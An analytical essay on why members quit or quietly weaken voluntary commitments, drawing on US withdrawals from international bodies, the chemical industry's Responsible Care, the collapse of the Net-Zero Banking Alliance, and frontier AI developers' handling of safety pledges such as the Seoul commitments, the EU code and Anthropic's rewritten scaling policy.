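In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged. The review had a deadline of 180 days, according to a blog post by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) on *Exit from International Organizations*. *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*, by the French policy institute IDDRI, describes the order as the first of four steps by which the country's existing scepticism became much more radical. On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies.

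Only six of the 66 bodies were formal organisations of the kind in the dataset, out of about 90 to which the United States belonged. That was still a break with the past, because the country had previously left 18 formal organisations in total and never more than two in a year. Many of the other 60 were coalitions, funds and UN programmes. A few, such as the United Nations University, did not have states as members, so there was nothing for the United States to leave. It stayed in the United Nations itself, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence.

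The list included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online and runs a task force on AI and human rights. In 2026 the United States also withdrew from the Open Government Partnership, in which governments work with civil society groups on plans to become more transparent. The United States had helped found both bodies in 2011. Neither has a founding treaty, so neither withdrawal would count in the dataset, but the lack of a treaty also makes them more similar to the voluntary AI bodies than UNESCO or NATO is.

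The Freedom Online Coalition could have done little to prevent the US exit, and changing its rules would probably not have helped. The decision came from a single review of all US memberships, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the administration chose to leave smaller bodies where it had less influence and whose work did not fit its foreign policy. The exit is therefore good evidence about Washington's priorities but very weak evidence about whether the coalition was working.

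The coalition's remaining governments may now agree more easily on what to say about AI and human rights. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all American companies, and the US government, which has the most direct power over them, has left the coalition. A stronger statement from the task force would be a sign of discipline only if it led a remaining government to change its own laws or purchasing. Otherwise the US departure looks more like hollowing out, even if every other member stays.

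Civil society groups had asked for the United States to be suspended from the Open Government Partnership before it withdrew. The request was probably not the main reason it left, because it was also leaving dozens of other bodies where nobody had asked for its suspension. Other states have left bodies whose members had penalized them or were trying to. South Africa left the UN's food and agriculture agency in the 1960s as other African countries tried to take away its vote over apartheid, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left a West African bloc that had suspended them after coups.

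The groups that wanted the United States suspended got a different outcome when it withdrew. Suspensions usually come with conditions for readmission, and almost 80% of suspended states eventually return, compared with about half of those that withdraw. Suspended states may return more often for reasons other than these conditions, such as the end of a military government. But withdrawing let the United States set its own departure terms, while a suspension would have let the Partnership say publicly what the United States had to fix.

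## Studies of industry programmes and the end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Counts of departing governments take each body's membership as given. For companies, who joined matters as much as who left, because some firms may want a programme's good name without intending to change anything. A programme has a problem even before anyone leaves if the worst performers are the most eager to join.

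### Who joined Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so when an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, uninvolved companies suffered too. According to Nash, trade associations tend to impose such codes in industries that the public and government distrust. AI may be becoming such an industry.

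Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A code might require a company to have a plan for reducing waste, but it did not set the size of the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's directors called the approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone for this.

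King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether an industry programme could improve its members' conduct without penalties. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and classed it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

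Members were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than non-members, which makes sense because such companies had the most to gain from improving the industry's reputation. But they were dirtier than other companies in the same branch, and more likely to work in dirty branches. This pattern fits adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the members it least wants, because they gain most from its protection. For example, a company sued over a spill can point to its membership as evidence that it was careful.

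The members may not have been as dirty as they looked. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. The measure also uses the number of employees to represent a plant's size, so a plant that produces a lot of chemicals per worker will look dirtier than it is.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branches of the industry. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That second comparison uses only companies that joined or left after 1990, so it is less likely to detect a real effect. The data therefore provide no evidence that membership sped up improvement and weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

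Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their previous pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined. If so, the programme reduced pollution mainly among non-members.

Some companies also left between 1991 and 1996, and this is one of the few datasets on quiet exits. King and Lenox found little evidence that the leavers or the newcomers differed from existing members in size, fame or pollution, so clean companies do not seem to have left to avoid being confused with dirty ones. This counts somewhat against Hirschman's worry that the best members go first, though there may have been too few leavers to reveal a modest difference.

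### What expulsion adds

Lenox and Jennifer Nash then compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises their finding that the more polluting firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while the cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

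Lenox and Nash suggest that a believable threat of expulsion deters poor performers from joining. They rightly present this as speculation, because a comparison of four programmes can't separate the effect of expulsion from the programmes' other differences. The students at Brown University who could vote each other out of a group also behaved better, but they had no choice about joining, so that experiment tested a different effect.

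Expelling a polluter doesn't by itself reduce pollution. Suppose eight members each emit 10 tons and two each emit 30. If the programme expels the two, its members' average emissions fall from 14 tons to 10, but the ten companies still emit 140 tons in total. Expulsion makes membership more informative to outsiders, but pollution falls only if customers, regulators or neighbours act on that information.

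Trade associations have few other penalties. Lenox points out that fines would probably attract antitrust regulators, who police collusion between competitors, and that members may not jointly boycott a company that breaks the code. A company can also escape any remaining penalty by resigning first. Lenox thinks Responsible Care depended on a few large companies, such as Dow and DuPont, and would probably have ended if they had left. An association can therefore survive expelling a small laggard, but it would hesitate to discipline one of its leaders.

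King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body backed by a regulator. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The commission would still have regulated an operator that resigned from the institute.

Responsible Care became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying the association had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory, externally verified security programme. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme. King is not a neutral source, and the 2000 paper mentions that the association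 was already moving towards outside verification. Still, two academics with public data seem to have influenced Responsible Care at least as much as the NYU centre influenced the Global Network Initiative by resigning from it.

### How the banks' alliance grew and shrank

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was also an industry body, though the United Nations had convened it. Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, meaning that removals from the atmosphere would balance any remaining emissions. They had to set targets and publish their progress. *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency for banks* (Iyer and Tan, 2025) reports that the alliance grew from 43 banks in 2021 to 144 banks in 44 countries by October 2024, when its members held 41% of global banking assets.

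Members had tightened the rules in March 2024. The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI, 2024) announced that targets would for the first time cover emissions linked to helping clients issue shares and bonds. This business was the largest source of some banks' attributed emissions.

Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024 and Wells Fargo followed two weeks later, according to ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*. Citigroup and Bank of America announced their departure on 31 December, Morgan Stanley on 2 January and JPMorgan soon afterwards. The six largest US banks had then all left. The biggest Canadian banks also left in January. By early April 2025, so had the Australian bank Macquarie and five Japanese banks.

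| Date | Members | Combined assets |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 (launch) | 43 | $29 trillion |
| October 2024 | 144 | $74 trillion |
| August 2025 | 125 | $41 trillion |
| October 2025 (closure) | About 120 | – |

Between October 2024 and August 2025 the alliance lost 13% of its members but 45% of its members' total assets. If the world's total banking assets stayed the same, its share fell from 41% to about 23%. The alliance still listed 125 banks, so anyone who followed only the number of members would have missed most of the decline.

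Both founding members and later joiners left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Proxy Preview's *The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, Climate Finance, and Banks' Accountability to Shareholders* lists Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley among the founding members, while the other three large US banks joined later in 2021. Two of those three, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, were the first to leave. They may have been less committed from the start, but two banks are too few to establish this.

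### Lawsuits and blacklists

Republican officials argued that shared climate commitments could break US antitrust law. Their theory was that banks that jointly promise to cut the emissions they finance are in effect agreeing to withhold money from oil, gas and coal companies. Ballotpedia's *Banks exit net zero alliance (2025)* noted that the banks left after officials made these arguments.

The alliance had a fairly good answer to the charge of a boycott, since each bank set its own targets. Its best defence was probably that, as campaigners had complained from the beginning, the rules did not oblige anyone to tackle fossil fuel financing. The campaign group BankTrack repeated this complaint in a release that appears in Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target*.

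A bank can rationally leave the alliance even if it expects to win in court. Suppose it puts the chance of a lawsuit at 5% and the cost of fighting one at $200 million. The expected cost is $10 million, so staying makes sense only if membership is worth more than that. Banks also faced possible penalties without a lawsuit. ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* describes warnings that members of climate alliances could lose business with US states.

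This pressure predated Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024. NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance, Critics Say Too Soon to Declare* recalled that Munich Re had cited "material antitrust risks" when it left a similar alliance of insurers, which then lost half its members. That alliance disbanded in 2024. The large US banks had put up with years of criticism but began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance a month after the election, most likely because the result made lawsuits and lost contracts seem more probable.

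The banks may instead have left because their promises were about to become expensive. In Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025), Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network said that the alliance's timetable required detailed transition plans and that banks around the world were "getting cold feet". The March 2024 tightening also fits this explanation. It would have mattered a good deal to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which do a lot of business helping companies issue shares and bonds.

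Both explanations can be true, since a bank that dislikes a new rule will welcome legal advice to leave. But if banks were leaving because of the cost of compliance, the departures should have stopped once the alliance relaxed its rules. If they were leaving to avoid being listed as members, the departures should have continued.

### Whether looser rules kept anyone in

On 15 April 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to relax its rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* compared the two versions. The alliance had previously told banks that they "shall" set targets, a word the old rules defined as mandatory, but now it only "recommended" doing so. The goal changed from limiting global warming to 1.5°C to keeping it well below 2°C while "striving for 1.5". The alliance also dropped the year-old requirement to cover share and bond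 issues, which would have applied from November 2025.

The vote followed a year-long review, which must have begun months before Goldman Sachs left. The exits therefore cannot have prompted the review, though they may well have affected its outcome. A director at the campaign group ShareAction told Argus Media that some of the biggest members had pressed the alliance to weaken its guidelines and then left anyway. If that is right, the alliance weakened its guidelines without keeping those members.

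HSBC left in July, Barclays on 1 August and UBS on 7 August. None of them complained that the rules were too strict. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) said the alliance had helped banks set their first targets and that this foundation was now in place. UBS (2025) gave almost the same reason and added that its expertise had grown. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition".

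These three exits are fairly good evidence that strict rules weren't the main problem, at least for European banks with a lot of American business. Relaxing the rules may still have kept some banks in. About 17 large banks left in the four months before the vote, while the best-known departures in the four months after it were Triodos, HSBC, Barclays and UBS. But the banks most exposed to American politics had mostly gone by April, so exits would probably have slowed however the members voted.

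The banks that stayed had other reasons to do so. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, ING, ABN Amro, Swedbank, SEB and Danske Bank reaffirmed their support in August. EU law already includes the goal of net zero, so these banks could not have escaped climate policy by resigning. In June, BNP Paribas had been questioning the value of membership, but it was reluctant to make headlines by leaving and discussed putting off a decision until the end of the year. Its membership in August therefore had little to do with the alliance's rules.

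The alliance definitely lost one member by relaxing its rules. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left on the day of the announcement and called the new rules "watered down". Its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), later argued for binding regulation in place of voluntary standards. Triodos is much smaller than JPMorgan, but it was the kind of member that might have objected if the rules were weakened again. In the terms of Clark and colleagues' model, the alliance lost a member that had valued the rule by offering other members a concession they had little use for.

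Barclays' explanation is also the clearest sign of an exit cascade. Managers at EU banks had earlier said that access to other banks was a reason for staying, and each exit reduced that benefit. Barclays could, however, have cited other banks' exits to avoid admitting a worry about American lawsuits. The large US banks were probably reacting to the same political threat, and the London banks partly to the US banks' departure. States rarely follow one another out of international organisations, perhaps because few such organisations lose two-fifths of their resources in four months.

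The alliance suspended its activities on 27 August, when UNEP FI (2025) announced a vote on ending membership and keeping only the guidance. On 3 October the roughly 120 remaining members closed it with immediate effect. Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) reports that Beneficial State Bank, a small Californian lender that had hoped to join, regretted losing the chance to learn from others and be held accountable. Lucie Pinson of the campaign group Reclaim Finance, however, said the alliance had always been meant to create an illusion of action and ward off regulation, and that its end at least made things clearer.

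### What share prices reveal

Two studies used the event-study method to examine how investors reacted to the alliance. This method compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from how the share usually moves with the market. If a bank's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, they would be expected to rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If they instead fall 0.8% on the day of an announcement, the difference of −2 percentage points is called the abnormal return. One bank's abnormal return could have other causes, so researchers average over many banks to see whether a pattern remains.

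*The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined. For a bank worth $100 billion, that is $2 billion, far more than the cost of staff and reports. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem conclude that investors believed the promises and expected them to be costly. Share prices did not react significantly when later members joined or when banks left. The researchers attribute this to the alliance's falling credibility as it weakened its governance and lost members.

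The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because the founders all joined at the launch, so any other bad news for large banks at that moment would look like an effect of joining. Investors may also have had a simple reason not to react to later signings. Once 43 banks had joined, they may have expected others to follow and adjusted prices in advance.

Hartanto and colleagues focused on the exits between December 2024 and August 2025, using a sample of 102 listed banks. They also found no significant average effect on the banks that left, though investors tended to react better when US banks left than when others did. If the US banks gained 1% and an equal number of other banks lost 1%, the average would be zero even though investors cared about every exit. Hartanto and colleagues think the pattern fits banks leaving to reduce legal and political risk and to save money.

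They also found, more surprisingly, that shares of the banks that stayed did worse than expected on several of the exit dates. Some of this could be chance, because testing 20 dates at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm. Other news about banks on the same days could also have contributed. Hartanto and colleagues think investors believed that staying in the alliance reduced a bank's value once the alliance was losing credibility.

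If that is right, each exit could have contributed to a cascade by making it a little more expensive for the remaining banks to stay. It also means that shareholders never gave managers a reason to be members, since they marked banks down for joining when the promises were credible and for remaining when they were not. The outside reward that club theory relies on would have had to come from customers or governments.

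HSBC lost several environmentally minded clients over its departure from the alliance. The Church of England Pensions Board raised the issue with both HSBC and Barclays, but neither bank rejoined.

### Whether the leavers changed their lending

Nearly every bank that left said that its climate goals had not changed. The obvious test of that claim is what the banks financed afterwards. According to Bloomberg's data, the six largest Wall Street banks provided $73 billion to oil, gas and coal projects between January and 1 August 2025, 25% less than in the same months of 2024. On the face of it, these banks cut their fossil fuel financing after dropping their promise to do so.

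The fall had much more to do with the oil market than with the banks' principles. Oil prices were low, and analysts at JPMorgan thought that global spending on new oil and gas production might be about to decline for the first time since 2020, which would reduce companies' need to borrow. To isolate the effect of leaving, a researcher would have to compare the banks that left with similar banks that stayed. If fossil fuel financing by the banks that stayed fell by 35% over the same months, the 25% fall among those that left would suggest that leaving had made them more willing to lend, whereas a 15% fall among the banks that stayed would suggest the reverse.

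HSBC's figures are even less useful because they cover a period when the bank was still a member of the alliance. It reported $54.1 billion of sustainable finance in the first half of 2025, up 19% on a year earlier, and left the alliance in July. The bank also decides for itself which deals count as sustainable.

A bank's lending might stay the same after it leaves because membership had never changed it. Lisa Sachs, who heads a centre on sustainable investment at Columbia University, argued in the Bloomberg report that banks exist to maximise returns under existing market conditions and so follow markets rather than create them. On this view, joining and leaving both mattered little to the climate. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% fall in founders' shares, unless investors took the promises more seriously than the banks did.

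Exits may also make the question harder to answer. The alliance had pushed banks to report their financed emissions in a comparable way, and Iyer and Tan warn that banks that leave may each adopt their own method. If a company stops publishing comparable figures when it leaves a body, outsiders lose the evidence that would show whether it kept its commitments.

### AI industry bodies

Researchers could not repeat King and Lenox's study with AI companies, because it relied on emissions data that the law made every factory publish, member or not. AI developers mostly choose which safety results to release. King and Lenox themselves thought such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. The Frontier Model Forum does screen companies before admitting them, which should reduce adverse selection, but like Responsible Care in the 1990s, it has no public record of expelling anyone.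 Membership is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful.

Antitrust law affects some AI commitments much more than others. When the Forum's members warn each other about a new way of attacking their models, they don't restrict anyone's business. A joint promise to delay a dangerous model is far riskier legally, because competitors would be agreeing to keep a product off the market. The commitments that would matter most for safety are therefore the easiest to attack in court. The banks' alliance reduced this risk by turning its requirements into recommendations, but it had little to offer after that.

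Lenox mentions that some antitrust experts suspect leading firms of using industry programmes to drive out cheaper rivals. Smaller developers might say the same of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch, if the three companies write its rules. Government supervision would weaken that complaint, which is one reason to regret that the companies' original plan for federal oversight stalled. Lenox also suggests that governments could allow some collusion that antitrust law now forbids, though they would have to weigh the gain against the risk of price-fixing.

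Political pressure could do more damage to the Forum than it did to the banks' alliance, because all six of the Forum's members are American. The alliance lost its six largest American banks within weeks but lasted another nine months because it had well over 100 members elsewhere, many of them under governments that supported its aims. If an American administration decided that the Forum was a cartel, every member would face the same threat at once, and nobody would be left to carry on. Governments can also encourage members to stay. A government that gave contracts only to members would make leaving expensive, much as the nuclear regulator did for power companies.

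The Forum has a clear advantage over the alliance because its members keep needing what it provides. HSBC and UBS could say that they had learned how to set targets and no longer needed help, and the alliance's guidance was public anyway. Attacks on AI models keep changing, so older warnings become less useful and members need new ones.

Losing one large member can be enough to stop a body. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a sister body for investment firms, suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the largest of them, left in January 2025. The Forum might cope better, because any two developers can still warn each other after a third has left. In a body of six, one exit would reduce the number of pairs that can exchange warnings from 15 to ten. That would remove a third of the pairs, and more than a third of the value if the departing member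 had the most advanced models.

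## Frontier AI safety pledges: refusing, part-signing and rewriting

None of the Frontier Model Forum's six members appears to have left it. Frontier developers have instead avoided commitments they dislike by refusing to sign, signing only one chapter, missing deadlines and rewriting their own policies. Any of these can weaken a commitment as much as a resignation would, and most attract less attention.

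### Looking for a formal exit

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no report of a company withdrawing from the White House accord, a set of safety promises that six American companies signed that September. On 3 December all six met the administration's AI task force to discuss carrying out the accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The search did not cover the Forum or the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026. The best evidence of whether anyone has left those two is the Forum's list of members and the Paris Call's list of signatories.

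Lists of participating companies can mislead. xAI signed the accord in September, but SpaceX attended the December meeting. Comparing the names would suggest one exit and one arrival, but xAI had become part of SpaceX, as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions.

The Paris Call is more confusing because its published signatory lists differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list also omits all four civil society signatories, who are unlikely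 to have withdrawn together overnight, so it is probably just incomplete.

The wording also varies between published versions. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters needing immediate results, while the Canadian text does not. When governments publish different signatory lists and texts for the same declaration, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has left it.

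The lack of exits is also weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because there are few frontier developers and the bodies are young. By June 2026 the Forum's members had a combined total of about 16 years of membership. If each member had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of no exits would be 0.95^16, or about 44%. The Forum has clearly done better than the Partnership on AI, which lost about 30% of its listed companies in one year. At that rate, the chance of no exits from the Forum would be well under 1%.

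Developers also usually have a less damaging option than leaving. Suppose a promise to delay risky releases burdens a company enough to make resigning worthwhile, but quietly changing its own definition of a risky release would lose it less goodwill than resigning in public. The company will change the definition. It would consider resigning only if somebody else controlled the definition, as the Global Network Initiative's board controls the standard in its assessments. Most AI pledges leave such definitions to the companies.

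### Refusing the EU's code, or signing a third of it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an exception because it is backed by a law, the AI Act. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

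Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google signed even though it complained that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

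Both companies were still subject to the Act, whose duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 whether or not a company had signed the code.

| Legal duty | Companies that signed everything | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it | Can follow the code | Must show compliance another way | Must show compliance another way |
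| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Can follow the code | Must show compliance another way | Must show compliance another way |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Can follow the code | Can follow the code | Must show compliance another way |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required | Required |

The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and warned other companies to expect more requests for information. In club theory, these advantages are the code's club good, and Meta evidently thought they didn't justify the burden of the extra measures. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $5 billion, so the company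 had good reason to take the Act seriously even while rejecting the code.

Meta's refusal doesn't show that it rejects safety commitments in general, since it belongs to the Forum and signed both the 2024 Seoul commitments and the White House accord. But no regulator enforces any of those promises. Meta may sincerely have thought that the code exceeded the law, or it may prefer promises that nobody can enforce. Either would explain the refusal. Comparing Meta's own compliance measures with the code's would be the best way to tell which is right, but outsiders mostly can't do this because companies send much of this material to the regulator confidentially.

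Part-signing was more informative. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected those that affected its training data and disclosures, so it promised more on safety than Meta did. A company that accepted the paperwork but refused the safety rules would also have "partly signed" a code, so which chapters a company signs matters more than how many.

Despite the refusals, nearly all the other leading Western developers signed the code. The Commission did not rewrite the text to win Meta over, and had little reason to, since Meta remained subject to the Act. A purely voluntary body would have had to either weaken its rule or go without the member.

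### The Seoul commitments and a late safety report

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

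The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later:

- With a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Without one on METR's count: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

So two-fifths of the signatories had apparently not kept the promise that was easiest to check. Some may have thought it no longer applied to them. 01.AI, for example, had given up training very large models. These companies could have said so in a sentence, but the commitments had no procedure for asking them. It can also be hard to decide whether a company has kept the promise. xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one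 in August.

None of the eight companies is known to have renounced the commitments. A company that ignores a promise keeps its name on the list and avoids the bad publicity of a withdrawal. The Paris Call praises the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for later cooperation, and Mistral signed the Call in November 2026 despite its earlier lapse. If organisers keep inviting companies whether or not they kept their last pledge, companies have little reason to withdraw from any pledge.

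Public complaints can put some pressure on a company that stays. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March but did not publish a short account of the model's testing until 16 April, or a fuller one until 28 April. The parliamentarians called this a breach of trust. They wanted Google to treat any public release as a deployment, publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name the outside testers.

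Google DeepMind replied in a statement to *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. When reporters asked about the missing report in April, Google had described the release as experimental.

Google's reply is difficult to refute because the Seoul text requires public transparency but doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for reporting on a particular model. The parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the commitment, since a safety report is much less useful after millions of people can use the model, but Google had the stronger argument about the wording. The parliamentarians' demand for a timetable was therefore more useful than their accusation, because anyone could check whether Google later adopted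 one.

The episode also illustrates why a frontier developer would rarely resign from a pledge like this. Resigning would have conceded the parliamentarians' point. As a signatory, Google could dispute what the promise meant and still get credit for making it.

### Anthropic's pledge to halt

Anthropic openly gave up a more demanding promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, whether or not OpenAI or Google also paused.

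In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved many of the strictest safeguards into the recommendations. According to *Time*, Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

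Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the evidence often didn't clearly support either pausing or continuing as usual. Governments had not followed with rules for all developers, and American politics had turned against regulation. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a well-resourced state.

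The main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A unilateral pledge is valuable mainly because it holds when rivals are not cooperating, so a company that keeps it only when competition is weak has promised very little. The more persuasive defence is that Anthropic had learned it would not keep the pledge, in which case dropping it was more honest than leaving it in place.

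The new policy also commits Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade itself against them, and report regularly on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders could learn more from these than from a threshold that the company never admits to crossing. But Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, warned that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Missing a roadmap goal is also easier than breaking a promise to stop. By the usual signs of hollowing out, Anthropic weakened its commitment on conduct while strengthening its commitment on disclosure.

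The change is awkward for the Seoul commitments too, because Anthropic had also promised there not to develop a model if it could not bring the risks below its thresholds. It did not have to withdraw, because each signatory sets its own thresholds and can revise them. A company can therefore change what the pledge requires of it by rewriting its own policy, even if the pledge's text stays the same.

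Later events partly support Anthropic's explanation that it wanted restraint to be collective. By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal advocate of developers slowing down, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Yet neither agreement Anthropic signed that autumn contains a promise to halt, and no collective pledge has replaced the individual one it dropped. The Paris Call commits developers to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training, but doesn't specify when they must use them.

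### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Other developers have made parts of their safety policies conditional on what their rivals do. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

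Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month has much the same effect, because it reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model can therefore stop qualifying for that level once another company has released one with the same capability.

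Anthropic's clauses grew broader over time. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state approaching catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite broadened the clauses further.

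A clause like this could work as an exit threat, because a rival that weakened its safeguards would expect others to follow and erase its advantage. Suppose the rival earns 8 units a month if every developer keeps strong safeguards, 10 if it alone weakens them, and 5 if everyone does. If the other developers have promised to keep theirs strong whatever happens, the rival weakens its safeguards and earns 10. But if the others will match it at once, weakening them would earn it only 5, so it keeps them and earns 8.

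The threat deters the rival only if the others respond quickly enough. Keeping its safeguards would earn the rival 80 units over ten months. If it weakened them and the others took six months to notice and respond, it would earn 10 units a month for six months and 5 a month for the remaining four, which is also 80. With any longer delay, the rival would earn more by weakening its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change in risk before acting is good practice, but it lengthens the delay.

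The threat also works only if the rival would dislike a general weakening. A developer that is behind may prefer one, because it could then release models faster and spend less on testing. If it would earn 9 units a month with everyone's safeguards weak, the clause gives it no reason to keep its own strong. The clause also gives no reason to a company that doesn't believe the risks are serious. These two kinds of developer are the most likely to trigger the clause.

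As written, the clauses look more like permission than threats. A good threat specifies exactly what the other side must avoid and what will happen if it doesn't. Under these clauses, the company "may" change something if a rival's safeguards are not comparable, and the company itself decides what is comparable. The clauses also contain no firm promise to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves. Conditional cooperation requires restoring safeguards as well as relaxing them, because otherwise each lapse leaves everyone's safeguards a little weaker than before.

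The weakest developer can then set the standard for the rest. If three companies have safeguards at levels 10, 9 and 8, and a newcomer releases an equally dangerous model at level 3, a clause like OpenAI's would let each of the three drop to just above 3. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents them from matching or undercutting the newcomer, but it also makes the clause a weaker deterrent, because the newcomer would still have the lightest burden.

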